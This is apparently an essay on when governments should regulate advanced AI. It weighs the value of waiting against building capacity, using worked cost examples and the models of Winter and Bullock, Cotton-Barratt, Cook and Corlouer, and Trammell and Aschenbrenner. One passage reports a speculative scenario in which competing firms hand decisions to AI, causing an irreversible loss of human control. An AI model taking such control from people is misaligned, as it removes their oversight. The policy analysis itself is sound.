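Rinehart borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment. For example, a mining company that owns land with copper under it can wait and dig only if the price rises. The right to decide later is valuable in itself, because the company avoids the cost of digging if the price falls. A regulator that can act now or wait has a similar right, and it gives up some of that flexibility when it adopts a rule.

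On this view, existing law already applies to AI in the meantime. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, and he also points to consumer protection law and the power to recall products. He admits that the regulator's flexibility leaves companies uncertain, which is why some of them ask for clear federal laws. He thinks the federal government should handle existential risks and that detecting them matters more than preventing them.

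The comparison with finance works only if the regulator has the option to act later. The mining company owns its land, but after 2000 the CFTC would have needed a new act of Congress to regulate most swaps. Detection also depends on having people who can examine new models. Rinehart's argument is therefore a better reason to postpone rules than to postpone hiring testers.

### When waiting costs less

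An invented example shows how much the value of waiting depends on the danger. Suppose a rule would cost society 10 and completely prevent a certain harm. There is a probability of 0.2 that the risk is real, in which case the harm would be 100. A government that acts now pays 10 whatever happens. A government that waits pays for the rule only if the risk turns out to be real, but the harm may arrive before it responds. If q is the chance of that, the expected cost of waiting is

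0.2 × (100q + 10(1 − q)) = 2 + 18q.

Waiting is better than acting now if its expected loss is less than 10, which is true when q, the chance of responding too late, is below about 0.44. So a government with a 40% chance of responding too late should still wait, because the rule would probably have been unnecessary. If the harm is 1,000, the expected loss from waiting rises to 2 + 198q, and waiting is better only if q is below about 0.04.

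Three of the premises of deferral affect q, the probability that a government responds too late, which can happen if its capacity does not grow, grows too slowly or goes unused. The fourth premise, that society can bear the harm, concerns the size of the harm. Dean Ball predicted that governments would respond in time, which implies that q is low. Response lags in the eight cases ranged from about a day to 45 years, which suggests that q varies greatly.

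Governments also have a third choice. Suppose q is 0.5, so that waiting costs 11. The government could spend 1 on expert staff, incident reports and the legal power to act quickly. If this cuts q to 0.2, the total cost is

1 + 2 + (18 × 0.2) = 6.6,

which is less than the cost of either acting now or simply waiting.

| | Act now | Wait | Build capacity and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 100 | 10 | 11 | 6.6 |
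| Harm of 1,000 | 10 | 101 | 42.6 |
| Harm of 100, early rule stops half of it | 20 | 11 | 6.6 |

Building capacity is not always enough. With a harm of 1,000, even a 20% chance of responding too late has a very high expected cost, so acting now is by far the best choice. But that assumes the early rule works. In the last row, the government knows too little to write a good rule, so its early rule stops only half the harm. Acting now then costs 10 + (0.2 × 50) = 20, and waiting costs no more than that even if the harm is certain to come first.

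When the harm is large and the early rule is weak, the government may want to do both. Suppose the harm is 1,000 and the early rule stops half of it, but the government can replace the rule with a fully effective one for another 10 if it has time. Adopting the weak rule and building capacity would then cost

11 + 0.2 × (0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 10) = 32.6,

compared with 42.6 for capacity alone. This depends on being able to replace the rule, as NIH could with its genetic engineering guidelines. If lock-in makes the weak rule permanent, adopting it costs 110, which is worse than simply waiting.

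The example also assumes that the rule costs the same later. If companies have built their products around the old situation, a late rule may cost 30 instead of 10. In the original case with a harm of 100, waiting would then be cheaper only while q is below about 0.29.

### Building capacity before writing rules

The lawyers Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend something close to the third choice. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while preparing to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. They argue that AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems would be able to do or how best to govern them, but Winter and Bullock think their military uses would make some government oversight inevitable. Because the necessary institutions take years to build, they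 want governments to start building them before the technology arrives.

Most of their proposals give governments information or people:

- Developers would report safety tests and security measures to the government. Under a rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months.
- Federal law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their company has not broken any law. SB 53 protects only certain employees, such as those whose job is to assess catastrophic risks.
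- Governments would hire more experts than they currently need, and might keep a reserve of people from companies whom they could call on in an emergency.
- Officials would help developers protect their models from theft, because a government cannot control the use of a model that a foreign power has already copied.

Winter and Bullock hold back on substantive rules because governments have often predicted technology badly. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. They also criticise SB 1047's fixed training-cost threshold of $100 million. A few months after the bill was vetoed, DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature.

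They go further than the example supports when they say that governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount of money" on these preparations. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost a thousand times over. In the example, cutting q from 0.5 to 0.2 is worth 5.4 if the harm is 100. A measure that costs 1 and has a 5% chance of achieving this is worth only

0.05 × 5.4 = 0.27,

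so the government should not buy it. If the harm is 1,000, the same measure is worth about 3, or three times its cost. Winter and Bullock have much larger stakes in mind, and their conclusion depends on them. Even then, money is not the only limit. There are few people who can test advanced models, and a useless programme may take them away from a good one.

### Objections from both sides

People who distrust regulators worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously and propose close oversight by elected politicians. But politicians can also misuse an agency, and White House control of the American AI testing centre has already deprived the public of the centre's model assessments. Winter and Bullock partly accept this point, and decided against recommending broader emergency powers because the government appeared to be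 using such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Giving a government the skill to test models is safer than giving it those powers, because the skill is harder to use against citizens or companies.

Others argue that private bodies could do most of the regulating. Winter and Bullock reply that even the main proposals for private regulation require a competent public office to license and supervise the regulators.

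People who want strict rules now can object that capacity does not help if a catastrophe comes before anyone uses it. In the example, this is why acting now is better when the harm is 1,000 and the rule works. Winter and Bullock answer that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the overall risk, because authoritarian states would continue their research. They also think AI could bring benefits as large as its risks, for instance by preventing a pandemic. These replies are more convincing against a ban on advanced AI than against rules that barely slow it down. A duty to protect models from theft, for example, would be useful because other countries are competing. Winter and Bullock add that supporters of strict rules should want better-informed regulators in any case.

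It is also unclear when a government should stop preparing and start regulating, as one reader pointed out in a comment on a shorter article by Bullock (2026). Winter and Bullock mention a partial solution, enacting rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test of its ability to help make weapons. This lets a government settle the principle in advance, while the political pressure is lower. But someone still has to decide whether the model has passed, and its developer has a strong reason to dispute the result.

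Another reader doubted that the United States could build this kind of expertise now. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which the reader thought would make it harder to keep expert staff. This is a serious problem for the strategy, because a new government can discard the capacity its predecessor paid for.

### Which work to do early

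Governments and charities also have to decide what kind of work to do first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, starts from Toby Ord's argument that people know less about more distant dangers, so detailed work on them now may turn out to be useless. Work that sets a good direction or attracts more people and money is less likely to be wasted, and others have longer to build on it. Ord therefore mostly favours doing this broader work early and detailed work on particular dangers later. For a government, that suggests hiring and training experts before writing detailed safety requirements, which is also the order Winter and Bullock prefer.

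Cotton-Barratt adds that nobody knows when the danger will come. If very capable AI arrives soon, only people working today can make it safer, whereas many others will have had time to help if it arrives in fifty years. Because each extra year of work tends to achieve less than the one before, a year spent preparing for early arrival may be worth more even if early arrival is less likely.

He compares human-level AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with its arrival in the 50 years after that (L, for later). When people have little idea how hard a problem is, he suggests, each doubling of the work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. One extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do before they need the solution. The relative value of extra work on the two scenarios is

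v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here v is the value of an extra unit of work now, p is the probability of the scenario, and n is how relevant today's work will be in that scenario. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess these ratios. A fourth ratio compares h, the work people had done on each scenario by 2015.

| Ratio | Median guess in 2015 | Range |
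|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| h(L)/h(S) | 3 | 1–10 |

With the medians, the formula gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario.

This first model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model makes the opposite assumption, that today's work attracts more work and the total keeps growing exponentially. What matters then is how much an extra unit adds in proportion to the work already done, so the ratio becomes

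p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

Work on the later scenario is now about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

The guesses were also very uncertain. The first model gives about 0.12 with everyone's lowest guesses and 153 with the highest. Many people now expect advanced AI sooner than the researchers did in 2015. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists forecasts for AI that could do all economically valuable work, with dates from 2027 to 2047. If the two scenarios were equally likely and nothing else had changed, even the second model would favour early work, by 3 to 1. But the other ratios have probably changed too, because people have done much more work on AI safety since 2015.

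In Cotton-Barratt's first model, if future regulators will increase the total work on a late danger tenfold before it arrives, an extra unit of work on it today is worth only a tenth as much as it would be without them. That is a good reason to do less now about dangers that will come late, but not about dangers that may come before those regulators are ready.

A later paper, *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), models charitable funders who can invest their money and spend it later. It concludes that these funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases, although they were spending at most 3%. The highest rate applied when making AI safe was hard and AI was likely to arrive around 2030. When the difficulty was the same but AI was likely to arrive only around 2050, the best rate was close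 to the 5% minimum.

Cook and Corlouer also modeled a clear warning shortly before advanced AI arrives. In their model, the warning improved the outcome considerably but also made it better to spend more beforehand, which surprised them. This result depends on their own guesses about things such as how quickly extra spending loses its effect. The gain from spending at the best rate was also modest, usually 5 to 15% over spending only the investment income. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expected warning justifies saving all the effort for later.

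### Why a richer society might buy more safety

Economists have another reason to expect more effort later. A society may spend more on safety as it gets richer, a change that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls a "pivot to safety". In the same way, a poor person may take a dangerous job because the extra pay makes a big difference, while a rich person gains less from the same pay and has a more comfortable life to lose.

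Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, applied this idea to the survival of civilisation. He suggested that people may be living in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy themselves but not enough wealth to spend much on preventing it. A newer version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, uses a simple formula for the yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation:

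δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

A is the level of technology, which determines how much society could consume. Society consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous process. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of risk. The exponents α and β determine how strongly the risk responds to technology and to consumption, and β is assumed to be larger than α.

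In their main simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Suppose technology doubles. If society consumes everything it can, the risk doubles as well. If it keeps its consumption at the old level, x falls to one half and the risk is multiplied by

2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

It could also raise consumption by 20%, so that x is 0.6, and the risk would still fall by 28%. Better technology can therefore make people both richer and safer, as long as they choose to spend enough on safety.

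Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a government that balances consumption and safety correctly may first let the risk to civilisation rise and later bring it down. In their simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the abstract of a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high".

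This argument supports growth, but only partly supports deferral. James Pethokoukis's article *AI acceleration*, in Faster, Please!, cites the model in arguing that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They also support safety measures today that are well targeted and do little to slow technology in general. Reporting duties and expert testers would probably meet both conditions.

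If the risk does not start to fall until about 2050 and very capable AI arrives in the 2030s, the greater willingness to pay for safety will come too late to help with the first dangerous systems. The simulation is only an illustration, so its exact dates are not reliable, but a trend that makes society safer over a century can still be of little use against a danger that arrives within ten years.

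### When competition gets in the way

The model's optimistic result assumes that one planner sets safety policy for everyone, but in practice many governments and companies make their own choices, and each may fear falling behind the others. Carl Shulman raised this objection in a 2019 online discussion of the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. A country that fears being conquered may develop dangerous weapons however rich it is, and its rivals may do the same. They might all prefer that nobody developed the weapons, but none of them can bring that about alone.

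Growiec and Prettner argue that a firm may want its staff to keep control of important decisions, but lose business to competitors that hand those decisions to faster and cheaper AI. They expect the eventual loss of human control to be irreversible. This is speculative, and firms do keep people in control where the law or their customers demand it. But if the claim is correct, a richer society could not simply buy more safety later, because it would no longer be in charge.

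Safety measures can also fall behind the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. If technology advances slowly, the yearly risk falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology speeds up, the risk falls too slowly and a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

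Faster progress can also be more dangerous when the risk comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Suppose AI companies double the pace of their experiments and finish in half the time. If the yearly risk more than doubles, the total risk goes up. This could happen if testers have too little time to examine one model before the next arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy can make this outcome less likely, though they do not claim it always does.

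They acknowledge that a severe and lasting failure of policy could overturn their main result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's finding that governments now spend far too little on existential risks. Growiec and Prettner also see "an alarming underinvestment" in AI safety, because in their model even a small chance of extinction justifies large spending, though their figures depend on the scenarios they chose. Trammell contributed to *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critical review of the first version that advised readers not to change their views much based on the model.

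### Relying on regulators that nobody has built yet

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, an authority weighs consumption against safety at every moment and everyone obeys it. Nobody has to create that authority, pay its staff or protect it from lobbyists. The model can show what good institutions would do with more wealth, but it is not evidence that they will exist. Pethokoukis states this assumption openly when he writes that rich countries can solve problems as they arise, "assuming adequate governance".

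Anyone who defers action because of future governance risks a similar mistake. In the example with a harm of 100, suppose officials expect a well-prepared government to have only a 20% chance of responding too late. They decide that they can afford to wait, and they save the 1 that they would have spent on preparing it. They expect to pay

2 + (18 × 0.2) = 5.6.

But the 20% forecast was reasonable only if someone paid for the preparation. If the officials rely on the forecast and skip the preparation, q stays at 0.5 and waiting costs 11, which is more than acting immediately.

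Cotton-Barratt's second model has the same problem. If today's work attracts later work, then people who do 10% less by some date will also have done 10% less by every later date, so the future effort that was supposed to make up for the cut shrinks too. Officials can also repeat the reasoning indefinitely. In 2027 they can leave the work to the government of 2030, which will have equally good reasons to leave it to the government of 2033.

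A government can sometimes rely on others without circular reasoning. A small country may reasonably plan to use the published findings of Britain's AI Security Institute, because its own budget has almost no effect on whether that institute exists. The British government cannot reason that way, because it sets the institute's budget. A legislature can also postpone detailed rules if it has already provided the money, staff and legal powers a later regulator will need. The EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI partly meets this condition, but Congress's exclusion of most swaps in 2000 did not.
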